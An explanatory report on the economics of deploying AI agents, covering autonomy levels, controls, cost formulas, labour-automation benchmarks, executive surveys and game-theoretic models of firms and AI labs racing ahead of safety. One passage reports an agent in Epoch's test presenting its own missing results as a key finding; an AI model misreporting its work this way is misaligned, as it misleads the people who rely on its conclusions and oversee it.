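# Economic incentives to automate work with AI agents, and the risk of outrunning controls

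## AI agents, production systems and controls

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by taking actions in other software, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Companies use agents to write and test code, handle IT requests, draft reports from internal records and serve customers. Ordinary software has posted invoices and reset passwords for decades by following steps a programmer wrote. An agent instead uses a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) to choose the steps as it works. This lets companies automate tasks that nobody could write out as rules. It also means that nobody knows in advance exactly what an agent will do, and agents can issue refunds and delete files.

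### One request, from question to refund

Customer support is an example of the difference. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a simulated online shop with 500 customers, 1,000 orders, a written policy and a set of functions for reading and changing the shop's records. A language model plays the customers. One of them, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions available. The policy allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. In that case, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to be told both amounts.

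A chatbot could explain the returns policy to a customer, perhaps very well, but she would still have to find the form herself or wait for an employee. A rules engine, an older kind of automation, follows conditions that a programmer wrote in advance: if the order has arrived and the customer ticks an item, start a return. It handles simple returns quickly and consistently. But it has no rule for a customer whose choice depends on an amount that nobody has calculated yet, unless the programmer anticipated that case.

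OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents in much the same way. It excludes software that contains a language model but doesn't let the model control the course of the work, such as a simple chatbot. The guide recommends agents for work that fixed rules handle poorly because it involves judgement, free text or a rulebook too complicated to maintain, and gives refund approval as one example. For other work, it says, conventional software may be enough.

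OpenAI describes an agent as having three parts: the model, the tools (functions the model uses to read or change other software) and the instructions. A program runs the model in a loop. On each pass, the model reads the conversation so far and picks an action, and the program returns the result. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, hits a limit or hands the case to a person.

For Mei Davis, the loop should go roughly like this. The agent asks for her email address, or her name and zip code, and finds her account. It reads the order and confirms that its status is "delivered", which the policy requires for a return. It looks up the other pet beds and chairs and calculates that the exchange would save her $41.64, while returning the bottle would bring back $54.04. It tells her both figures, and she picks the return. The agent then lists the order number, the item and the card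 that will receive the refund, and waits for an explicit yes before calling the return function. The policy permits refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The order's status changes to "return requested", and the shop emails her instructions for sending the bottle back. If her request had fallen outside what the agent can do, the policy would have required it to transfer her to a human.

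Chen, Liu and Yu (2026), in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, sort a service agent's actions into messages to the customer, read-only lookups, and "backend writes", which change the firm's records. In the story above, all but one of the agent's actions are messages or lookups, and the single write carries most of the risk to the shop. If the agent had booked the exchange first, the policy's limit of one change per order would have ruled out the return the customer preferred.

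Yao and colleagues pass an agent only if the shop's database ends up in the one correct state and the agent has given the customer the figures she asked for. They note that this test can miss policy violations. An agent that issued a return without waiting for the customer to confirm would break the policy but could still pass.

### A ladder of autonomy

Autonomy is how much an agent may do before a person must approve or review it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that it is a design decision rather than a property of the model. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before each action, while a mediocre agent running unmonitored in the background has a lot. They grant that capability influences autonomy, and a firm would normally consider how good its agent is. But even with a better model, the approval step stays until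 someone at the firm removes it.

An agent's autonomy also differs from the range of actions it can take. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. Such an agent can run unsupervised all day and affect very little. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, makes the same distinction in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and calls the range of possible actions the "action-space". A support agent that can read orders but not change them has a small action-space, even if no employee ever looks at its work.

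Engineers defined levels of automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. The levels of driving automation for cars are a later example. Feng and colleagues define five levels for AI agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. IMDA adapts these into four levels. The levels below are based on when one of a firm's own people looks at what the agent does, which is a useful distinction for a firm handing over work.

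| Rung | What the agent does with a refund | When an employee looks |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests | Drafts a reply and proposes a refund | Before anything happens; the employee issues the refund |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the refund, then issues it on an employee's yes | Before the refund goes out |
| Acts with sampled review | Issues the refund | Afterwards, in a sample of cases |
| Acts alone | Issues the refund | Only if a customer complains or an alarm goes off |

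Mei Davis's confirmation does not count as approval in this sense, because it establishes only what she wants, not whether the shop owes it to her.

The largest step is from the second rung to the third, because errors then take effect before any employee sees them. The step from the third to the fourth is easier to miss because nothing changes at first for the customer or the agent, but the firm loses a way of finding out how often the agent gets things wrong. Feng and colleagues' observer level covers both rungs. It lets the user read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but not otherwise intervene. IMDA's top level, where a person "may" audit the agent's actions afterward, also covers both. For economic analysis, it seems better to separate them. When an agent acts alone and neither a person nor another system reliably checks its results, this is unchecked deployment.

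One agent can have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. IMDA describes the IT-support agent at Dayos, an automation company in Singapore. The agent resolves password resets itself, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of those cases biweekly. When a connection between two systems fails, the agent works out the probable cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle security changes.

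An agent's rung on paper may also differ from its rung in practice. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a page of guidance from Amazon's cloud business, gives the usual reason, which is that people who have to review every action start to approve without reading. An agent that formally needs approval then acts more or less alone. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take, since a low rate of overruling may be a sign of rubber-stamping. It may equally be a sign of a good agent, so the rate is weak evidence unless someone also checks a sample of the approved cases.

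### What production means

Engineers use "production" to mean the live systems that customers and the business depend on, as opposed to test systems. The shop in *τ-bench* is a test system, so Mei Davis is fictional and no bottle will be shipped. If the same agent were connected to a real shop's order database and payment provider, the same function call would move real money.

An employee who asks a chatbot for a draft reply can read it before sending it and delete it if it is wrong, before the error has any effect. An agent's error in production takes effect as soon as the agent acts. Chen and colleagues describe the result as an incorrect refund, cancellation or booking rather than just an incorrect response.

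Other systems and people respond to what an agent does. Warehouse staff expect a parcel, a bank pays out, or a customer reads an email and makes plans. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can reschedule them after a mistake, with one that emails people outside the firm. It notes that changes are hardest to undo when they trigger further obligations, as a contract or a sale does. The agent's own later steps may also build on the mistake. In IMDA's example, an invented inventory figure leads to orders for far too much or too little stock.

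An agent that misunderstands the refund policy may apply the mistake to every similar request, whereas an employee would get it wrong only for the customers on their shift. IMDA warns that because agents work so fast, oversight may not catch the problem before the harm occurs. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for how many systems, customers or records one error can affect.

Some production errors are minor. Mistakenly refunding a water bottle loses little money, quite possibly less than it would cost to have someone check all such refunds. The line between draft and production is also less clear than it sounds. Code that an agent writes is a draft until somebody deploys it, but if the reviewer barely reads it first, the review removes little risk.

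### The ordinary controls

Controls are the checks, permissions, monitoring and recovery measures that limit what an agent can do and how much harm an error causes. Permissions restrict which systems the agent can reach and what it can do there, so it might be able to read any order but not change a price. Approval makes the agent wait for a person's decision before certain actions, such as large refunds. Testing runs the agent on trial cases before it is used with customers, and repeats them because the same request can lead to different actions. Monitoring records what the agent does in production and alerts someone to unusual activity, such as a sudden rise in refunds. Rollback returns a system to its state before a change.

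Each of these can be strong or weak depending on how the firm builds it. IMDA advises firms not to rely on written instructions to keep an agent away from a tool when they can block the tool itself. *τ-bench* uses both approaches. In one setting, the software rejects any payment method that isn't on the customer's profile, so an agent that misreads the rule gets an error message. In the other, an airline, the software doesn't check whether the rules permit a cancellation. The agent has to apply the rules itself, and if it misreads them, it can cancel a flight that it shouldn't.

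Rollback does not undo effects outside the restored system. Restoring yesterday's database corrects the shop's records, but it does not recover money from a customer's account or unsend an email.

According to Chen and colleagues, controls also require more computing, cause delays and make customers answer extra questions. A firm that treats every request as difficult adds these burdens to thousands of simple returns, but it accepts preventable failures if it treats them all as routine. They propose sending only complicated requests down a slower path, where the model re-examines each write before making it. There are several other ways to decide which actions to check.

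### Two choices that can move at different speeds

A firm that uses agents therefore chooses both how much to automate and how much to control, and it can change one without changing the other. Giving agents more autonomy may only require a change of settings. According to IMDA, each user or organisation of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, can set the default permissions for a project, looser for a prototype and stricter for anything connected to production. Controls generally take more work, because somebody has to write the test cases, build the logs, train the reviewers and find out which changes the firm can undo.

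An organization can delay automation until its controls are ready. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, gave two coding agents to its own developers in October 2025. According to IMDA, it kept the agents off critical infrastructure and did not let them connect to outside tools through MCP, a common standard for such connections. During this phase, GovTech began setting up the central logging and monitoring that a wider release would need, and only then started to extend the agents to other agencies. But GovTech is a public body with no competitor about to undercut it. The central question is whether firms with competitors increase agents' autonomy faster than their controls allow, and what would lead them to do so.

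The online shop faces a small version of this. Suppose its support agent now prepares refunds and an employee approves each one. If the shop lets the agent issue refunds alone, it saves the employee's time from the first day but discovers wrong refunds only later, if at all. Whether the change pays depends on how much the agent saves on each request, how much a check costs, how often the agent refunds wrongly, and how much of the resulting loss falls on the shop rather than on somebody else.

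## What a firm gains by handing a task to an agent

The shop can work out whether the change pays with a formula:

*net gain per task = human cost − agent cost − checking cost − (failure rate × share of failures missed × loss per failure)*

The part in brackets is the expected loss, which is the probability that a failure gets through multiplied by its cost. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that an employee handles a support ticket for $6.00 and an agent does it for $0.80. The agent gets 3% of tickets wrong, and each failure costs the shop $90. A reviewer can check every ticket for $1.50 each and catches 70% of the failures.

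| Per ticket | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Human cost saved | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Agent cost | −$0.80 | −$0.80 |
| Checking cost | $0.00 | −$1.50 |
| Expected loss from missed failures | −$2.70 | −$0.81 |
| Net gain | $2.50 | $2.89 |

Automating the ticket saves money with or without review. It saves slightly more with review, which costs $1.50 and prevents $1.89 of expected loss, but if the agent were somewhat more reliable, skipping review would save more.

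The shop is probably least sure of the failure rate, and review also protects it against a wrong guess. If the rate is 6%, the shop loses 20 cents per ticket without review but still gains $2.08 with it.

Employees get tickets wrong too, so comparing the agent with a perfect employee makes automation look worse than it is. If an employee makes a $90 mistake on 1% of tickets, the human cost per ticket is really $6.90, and both gains rise by 90 cents. On the other hand, somebody has to redo the ticket when a reviewer rejects the agent's attempt. This adds only about 13 cents per ticket here, but it can become the largest cost in work where the agent usually fails. The $90 covers only the shop's own loss, so the calculation leaves out anything the customer loses unless the shop has to pay for it.

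### Costs and benefits outside the formula

Before the agent can handle tickets, the shop has to connect it to the order system, write test cases and train reviewers. If this work costs $100,000, the shop needs about 34,600 tickets, at a gain of $2.89 each, to recover the money. A large retailer might handle that many in weeks. A shop with 2,000 tickets a month would need more than 17 months, and by then the model it started with would probably be out of date.

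The 80 cents for the agent is mostly a computing bill. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text that is often shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest public models, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a ticket would cost $0.80 if the model read 50,000 tokens and wrote 10,000. The input adds up because the model rereads the conversation on each pass of its loop, although Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text stored from an earlier pass.

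Speed can also be worth money. An agent can answer at 3 a.m., and many copies can work through a Monday backlog at once, but a single agent isn't always quick. In simulations of computer-use tasks, which involve operating ordinary programs, OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model needed roughly 40 minutes per task, down from roughly 75 for an earlier model. That is fast enough for overnight bookkeeping but too slow for live customer chat.

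Agents also make it worthwhile for a firm to do some work it would never have paid a person to do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions otherwise infeasible software migrations that the company's engineers completed with the model's help. For such work, the formula should start with the value of the new output rather than the human cost, which the firm would never have paid. That value is harder to estimate than a wage and easier to exaggerate.

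Finally, a firm may gain by waiting for better models. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than its predecessor, so the 80-cent ticket would have cost $1.00 with the older model. The cost of a job can fall further than token prices do, since a newer model may need fewer tokens. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor on a test of multi-step professional assignments at less than a third of the cost. Its token prices were only 20% lower.

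Even so, the shop has little reason to wait. It would give up $2.89 on every ticket in the meantime to save perhaps 50 cents on each one later, and if it starts now, it can usually still switch to the newer model. Waiting is worth more when today's gain is small or negative, or when a new model would force the firm to rebuild its integration.

### What agents can complete alone

A 3% failure rate may be reasonable for simple tickets, but agents fail much more often on larger projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

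The agent gets the client's brief and files, then works without help. Human evaluators compare its result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The index's main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the professional.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5% on the index. Many failures were basic. The evaluators found corrupted files in 17.6% of the agents' deliverables and incomplete work in 35.7%, and some agents handed in an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. By mid-2026 the best score was 15.8%, for Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of this increase came from a better setup. The Center, which developed the index with the data company Scale AI, gave the agents up to 24 hours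 per project and more than 30 professional applications, and had a second agent criticize the first one's work. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 41.3%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

A rising score matters to a firm because it usually can't tell in advance which projects the agent will complete. Suppose the firm always tries the agent first and hires a freelancer if the result is unusable. It budgets $150 per project for computing, as the Center for AI Safety did for Fable 5. Checking a result took the evaluators 11.4 minutes on average, which costs about $4 at the freelancers' average hourly rate. The firm spends this $154 on every project and saves the freelancer's fee only when the agent succeeds. The table applies these costs to all three scores to isolate the effect of the success rate.

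| Automation rate | Expected saving on a $633 project | Expected saving on a $200 project |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (October 2025) | −$138 | −$149 |
| 15.8% (mid-2026) | −$54 | −$122 |
| 41.3% (November 2026) | +$107 | −$71 |

On a project of average price ($633), the firm breaks even at a success rate of about 24%. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% was a large technical improvement, but it gave the firm no reason to start using the agent on such projects. At 41.3%, the firm saves money by trying the agent on every one of them. Automation may therefore come in jumps even if the models improve smoothly. Cheaper computing has a similar effect. If the budget fell to $50, the $200 project would go from a loss of $71 to a gain of about $29.

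These numbers are rough. The $150 is a maximum, not the average cost, and the calculation ignores delays and any bad work that the check misses. It also applies the same success rate to cheap and expensive projects. The Center's findings offer some support for this, since agents did not succeed less often on projects that had taken people longer. But the projects that Manus completed in 2025 accounted for only 1.2% of the total price of all the projects, about half its automation rate.

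Mazeika and colleagues call their measure of savings "autoflation". For each project, they take the lower of the professional's price and the cost of an agent that succeeded, then calculate how much this lowers the total price of all the projects. The measure leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking the agents' work. It shows what a firm would save if it knew beforehand where agents would succeed, so real savings should be lower.

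The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or belonging to a team, which is a good part of most office jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested agents on the regular work of their employer, the research group Epoch AI. The best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding, which someone who read only the conclusion could easily have believed.

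Newer models have not changed this result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard. However, Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, from the earlier test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that task. If a test drops tasks once agents master them, agents can keep failing it even as the organization hands them more tasks.

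### Expected and realized savings

If AI saves firms money on many tasks, the savings should eventually show up in their overall results. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a working paper published in February by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The survey is better designed than most business surveys about AI. Central banks run the panels in the first three countries, and Macquarie University runs the Australian one. In the US and the UK, recruiters phone executives to confirm their position, and nobody pays them to take part, which matters because paid online surveys can attract many impostors.

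Between November 2025 and January 2026, the researchers asked executives how AI had affected employment and productivity at their own firms over the past three years, and what effect they expected over the next three. The researchers defined productivity as sales per employee. Executives chose from five answers, ranging from a decrease of more than 5% to an increase of more than 5%, with "no impact" in the middle. To calculate averages, the researchers counted small effects as 2.5% and large ones as 7.5%.

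About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity. The average gain was 0.29% over three years. For the next three years, the executives expected an average gain of 1.4%, and those in the US expected 2.3%. Because 60% of executives expected no effect, most of this optimism comes from a minority.

The 0.29% figure is weak evidence about agents in particular. The survey covers every kind of AI, from text generators to robots, and the last responses came in January 2026, when agents could complete only a few percent of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. The five answer choices are also coarse, so an executive whose firm had gained half a percent might well have chosen "no impact".

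Sales per employee can also miss real savings. Suppose support staff make up 5% of a shop's workforce and agents take over a fifth of their work. This frees 1% of the shop's labor, but sales per employee don't rise until the shop sells more or employs fewer people. Similarly, the $6.00 in the formula becomes money only if the shop cuts its payroll or the employee does other useful work. UK executives who expected AI to reduce employment thought about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. If they are right, many firms will collect the savings slowly, as employees leave and nobody replaces them.

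This may help explain why studies of single tasks and studies of whole economies seem to disagree. Yotzov and colleagues cite an example of each. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found large productivity gains among customer-support staff at a software firm. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment in Denmark as of 2024. Both results can be right if employees finish tasks faster but their employers have not yet changed how many people they hire or what those people do.

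A separate survey of nearly 750 executives, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), similarly found little evidence of a near-term fall in overall employment, although larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforces and routine clerical roles were already declining.

It is hard to say how far to trust the forecasts. Yotzov and colleagues point out that executives in their panels have a good record of predicting their own sales and employment a year ahead. Firms that forecast one percentage point more sales growth later reported about half a point more. That record is some reason to trust the forecasts, but next year's sales are much easier to predict than what a fast-changing technology will do in three years. The forecasts at least show that many firms are making decisions about AI based on savings they have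 not yet seen.

### How much of the saving goes to supervision

A common explanation for the small gains so far is that employees spend the time they save on checking and fixing AI output. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a survey of 1,150 US workers by the coaching platform BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. In the previous month, 40% of the workers had received "workslop", meaning low-quality AI-generated work that they or a colleague then had to redo. The researchers estimated the lost productivity at $9 million a year for a workforce of 10,000.

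BetterUp is a vendor that may benefit when employers worry about how their staff work, so the estimate deserves some caution. A bigger problem is that it covers only the cost of bad AI work and leaves out the time that good AI work saved, so it can't show whether a firm gained overall. The workers were also describing work they received from other people, which is different from supervising an agent.

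The NBER survey doesn't come from a vendor, but the researchers did not ask about supervision. Either heavy supervision or light use could produce the near-zero effect they found. US employees in a companion survey reported using AI for about 1.8 hours a week. Saving a quarter of that time would free about 1% of a 40-hour week, and firms would turn only some of that into higher sales or a smaller payroll. Light use therefore seems enough to explain most of the result.

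For a particular task, the formula gives the review cost that would cancel the gain from using an agent. In the example, the agent saves $5.20 per ticket before checks and failures, and review costs $1.50. Review would have to cost $4.39 to cancel the gain, nearly three-quarters of the price of doing the ticket by hand. That is unlikely if the reviewer only compares a refund with an order, but more plausible for a legal memo or a data analysis, where finding a mistake may mean repeating much of the work.

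Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index needed 11.4 minutes to judge projects with a median length of 11.5 hours, less than 2% of that time. But they only had to accept or reject the agent's work, and they could compare it with a professional's finished version, which a firm normally lacks. The Epoch test is closer to office work, where an employee gets a draft that is about two-thirds right and has to find and fix each mistake. When a draft is worth keeping but can't be used without such corrections, supervision probably uses up most of the saving.

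Firms would save more if a second AI system could do the checking. The Center for AI Safety tried this in mid-2026 with an automated judge that opened the deliverables and inspected them as a client would. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators accepted 6.25%, so at least 65% of the projects the judge accepted were unacceptable to the humans. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order. A firm could therefore use such a judge to choose between agents, but it would still need a person to decide whether a particular piece of work was good enough to send to a client.

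## How competition pushes firms to automate sooner and further

So far, the online shop has weighed its savings against its costs as if it had no competitors. With a competitor, it also has to consider what happens if the other shop automates first.

Competition can lead a firm to give agents a larger share of its work than it otherwise would, or to give them the same work earlier, before its controls are ready. A firm can do one without the other. For example, a bank might automate most of its back office after two years of trials, while a shop might connect a single untested agent to its refund system.

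### Rushing before the controls are ready

Suppose two shops sell similar goods. Each has an agent that could issue refunds on its own, but the agent's test cases and alerts will take another six months. Each shop can rush, releasing the agent now, or wait. The table shows each shop's profit in illustrative units, with shop A's first.

| | Shop B waits | Shop B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop A waits** | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
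| **Shop A rushes** | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

If only one of two competing shops rushes to automate, it cuts its costs early, lowers its prices and takes customers from the other. If both rush, neither gains customers, and the price cuts leave both earning less than if they had waited.

If B waits, A earns 12 by rushing and 10 by waiting. If B rushes, A earns 7 by rushing and 5 by waiting. Rushing is better for A whatever B does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy, and the same holds for B. Both shops therefore rush and earn 7 each, although each would earn 10 if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when neither shop is reckless or badly informed. Promising each other to wait doesn't help much, because each shop gains by breaking the promise.

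These payoffs leave out the cost of failures. If an agent released early has a 10% chance of causing a failure that costs its shop 30, the expected loss is 3. Subtracting 3 from the payoff of any shop that releases early gives a different game.

| | Shop B waits | Shop B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop A waits** | 10, 10 | 5, 9 |
| **Shop A rushes** | 9, 5 | 4, 4 |

Now waiting is better for each shop, whatever the other does. Rushing had gained a shop 2 in either case, so any expected loss above 2 reverses the result.

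But the loss deters only a shop that expects to pay it. If customers bear half of the 3, the shop subtracts 1.5 and rushing dominates again, which is one argument for making firms liable for harm to customers. Rushing also dominates if the shop would pay in full but thinks the chance of failure is 5%. Before release a shop has little data on how often its agent fails, so two shops in the same position could easily disagree, and the more optimistic one would rush. The cautious shop would still be right to wait, but it would earn 5 instead of 10 because of the other's mistake.

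Shops also compete repeatedly over years. In the first game, suppose each shop waits as long as the other does, but rushes forever after if the other ever rushes. A shop that rushes first gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in every later round. Waiting is then at least as profitable overall if a shop values next round's profit at 40% or more of this round's. That threshold is not demanding, but each shop has to be able to see whether the other has rushed. Competitors can easily find out that a shop has a new support agent, but not whether anyone tested it.

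### Automating too much even if nothing fails

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models the other effect, in which competing firms automate more work than is good for them as a group. The argument starts from the fact that workers are also customers and does not involve unreliable agents.

In the model, *N* identical firms each choose what share of their tasks to automate. Automating a task saves *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI. Firms start with the easiest tasks, so each further task costs more to integrate. Once a firm has automated a share *α* of its tasks, integrating the next one costs *kα*, where *k* is the rate at which the cost rises.

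Each automated task also displaces a worker, who then spends less on the industry's products. The lost sales per task, *ℓ*, depend on the wage *w*, the share of income *λ* that workers spend on those products, and the share of lost income *η* that they recover through new jobs or benefits:

*ℓ = λ(1 − η)w*

The firms split the industry's sales equally. When one firm automates a task, the industry therefore loses *ℓ* in sales but the firm itself loses only *ℓ/N*. It keeps automating until the saving from the next task equals the integration cost plus its own lost sales, or *s = kα + ℓ/N*. Solving for *α* gives the rate each firm chooses for itself:

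*private rate = (s − ℓ/N) / k*

If the firms instead picked one common rate to maximize their combined profit, they would count the whole loss:

*cooperative rate = (s − ℓ) / k*

Suppose the wage is 1 and the AI costs 0.30 per task, so *s* = 0.70. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products and recover 30% of the income they lose, so *ℓ* = 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. With *k* = 1, the formulas give the rates below. The last column compares each firm's profit with its profit if nobody automated.

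| | Share of tasks automated | Profit gain per task |
|---|---|---|
| Firms cooperate | 35% | 0.061 |
| 2 competing firms | 52.5% | 0.046 |
| 10 competing firms | 66.5% | 0.012 |

In this model, ten competing firms automate nearly twice as much as they would if they decided together, and so give up about four-fifths of the available profit gain. Their workers also lose more income. Over-automation therefore wastes income rather than transferring it from workers to owners.

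The formula for the private rate doesn't include other firms' choices, so a firm that fully understands the trap still automates 66.5% of its tasks. A monopolist would stop at 35%, because it would bear all the lost sales itself. Better AI doesn't help either, because if AI also produces more per task than a worker, each firm automates further to win market share, and the gains cancel out when every firm does the same.

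Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use the model to compare policies. Their formulas give these results for the ten-firm example:

| Policy | Private rate | Cooperative rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 35% | 31.5 |
| Universal basic income | 66.5% | 35% | 31.5 |
| Tax on profits | 66.5% | 35% | 31.5 |
| Retraining that halves *ℓ* | 68.3% | 52.5% | 15.8 |
| Workers receive half of profits | 65.5% | 35% | 30.5 |
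| Five of the ten firms cooperate | 52.5% (members) | 35% | 17.5 |
| Tax of 0.315 per automated task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

A basic income and a profit tax change how much money firms make, but not whether automating one more task is profitable. Retraining narrows the gap, mainly because more automation becomes harmless once displaced workers find decent jobs. The automation tax closes the gap because it charges each firm for the share of lost sales that falls on its rivals, which is nine-tenths of the total.

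This model concerns lost consumer demand, not accidents. The AI in it makes no mistakes and needs no checking. An automation tax would give a firm no reason to test an agent before releasing it, and even perfect testing would not change the 31.5-point gap.

The baseline also assumes a single industry, a single period, fixed wages, and owners who spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax the last two assumptions and let new firms enter. The gap sometimes shrinks, but it disappears only if owners spend enough of the savings on the industry's products or if wages fall nearly to the cost of the AI. Their result reverses if displaced workers move into better-paid jobs. Automation then raises sales, but each firm gets only part of the benefit, so firms automate too little.

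The spending assumption seems the hardest to accept for a single industry. Support staff don't spend half their wages at online shops. If they spent 5%, then with ten firms the gap would be about 3 points. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas answer that layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in all the others, so a one-industry model understates the problem. That is fair, but it makes the model an account of the whole economy, where the damage depends on AI displacing workers faster than they can find new jobs. They acknowledge that this has not yet happened on the necessary scale.

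### Races that endanger every competitor

In the rush-or-wait game, a shop's failure harms only that shop and perhaps its customers. But among the companies that build the most advanced AI, one firm's haste might ruin its competitors too.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms that each choose how fast to advance their technology, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate and determines how capable an AI system can be without danger. Once the leading firm exceeds that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their future profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's, so both are tempted to advance faster than safety research.

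Fudenberg and Koh ask when the firms would keep racing at full speed and when they would stick to the safe pace, which the paper calls pacing. The answer depends on two cutoffs for the risk of disaster. In the formulas, *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it.

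- If the risk is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), pacing can't last, because either firm gains by racing.
- If the risk is above (1 − *g*)*α*, constant racing can't last, because even a firm whose rival never slows down gains by keeping to the safe pace for a while.
- Between the two cutoffs, either pattern can sustain itself.

Suppose *α* is 2 and *β* is 1. If safety research moves at half speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At 90% of full speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A constant risk of 0.3 would rule out pacing in the first case and racing in the second. Faster safety research favors pacing because a firm that keeps to the safe pace gives up less growth.

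Higher risk also favors pacing, for the same reason that an expected loss of 3 made the two shops wait. Patience favors it too, because the danger in a race usually grows with time and a patient firm gives later dangers more weight. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain unless the risk is very high, because a firm that can hide its progress for some months can build a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track unreleased models could help.

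In the middle range, a firm can't bring about pacing by slowing down on its own. If its rival keeps racing, the firm only loses its lead.

Some of the model's assumptions make restraint easier than it probably is. Both firms know the risk, there are only two of them, and each would lose everything in a disaster. In reality, a firm may underestimate the danger or hope that its competitor will take the blame. Other assumptions make restraint harder, since the firms care only about profit and can't speed up safety research by spending more on it.

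*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how quickly three competing labs would move from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, they would take 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a probability of about 4%.

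These figures rest on assumptions and aren't forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the competition so that the labs race at the assumed speed. The more useful result is that the contest for commercial leadership accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule, averaged over two ways of doing the calculation. The rest comes from each lab ignoring the risk it creates for the others. If the catastrophe probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share falls to 44%.

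Gan also finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. In Gan's model, the accord can lower the risk, but the labs race as fast as before because safety controls alone don't remove the reason to hurry.

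Both models describe AI developers, and little in them applies directly to a shop with a refund agent, because a wrong refund doesn't bankrupt the shop's competitors. The nearest equivalent for ordinary firms would be a failure so bad that customers or regulators turned against everyone's agents, including those of firms that had waited to deploy them.

### People and language models in a race game

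These models assume that firms work out what is best for them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested what people do in a race. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid more in every round, whatever the other player did.

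The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the players didn't know when it would end. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, and tied players split it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earnings from each round. A winner who had always played Unsafe faced the maximum risk of a setback, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the pair. A winner who had played Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

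Two players who always choose Safe for nine rounds earn 59 points each. Two who rush by always choosing Unsafe can expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk is 10%, but 27 if it is 60% and only 7 if it is 90%.

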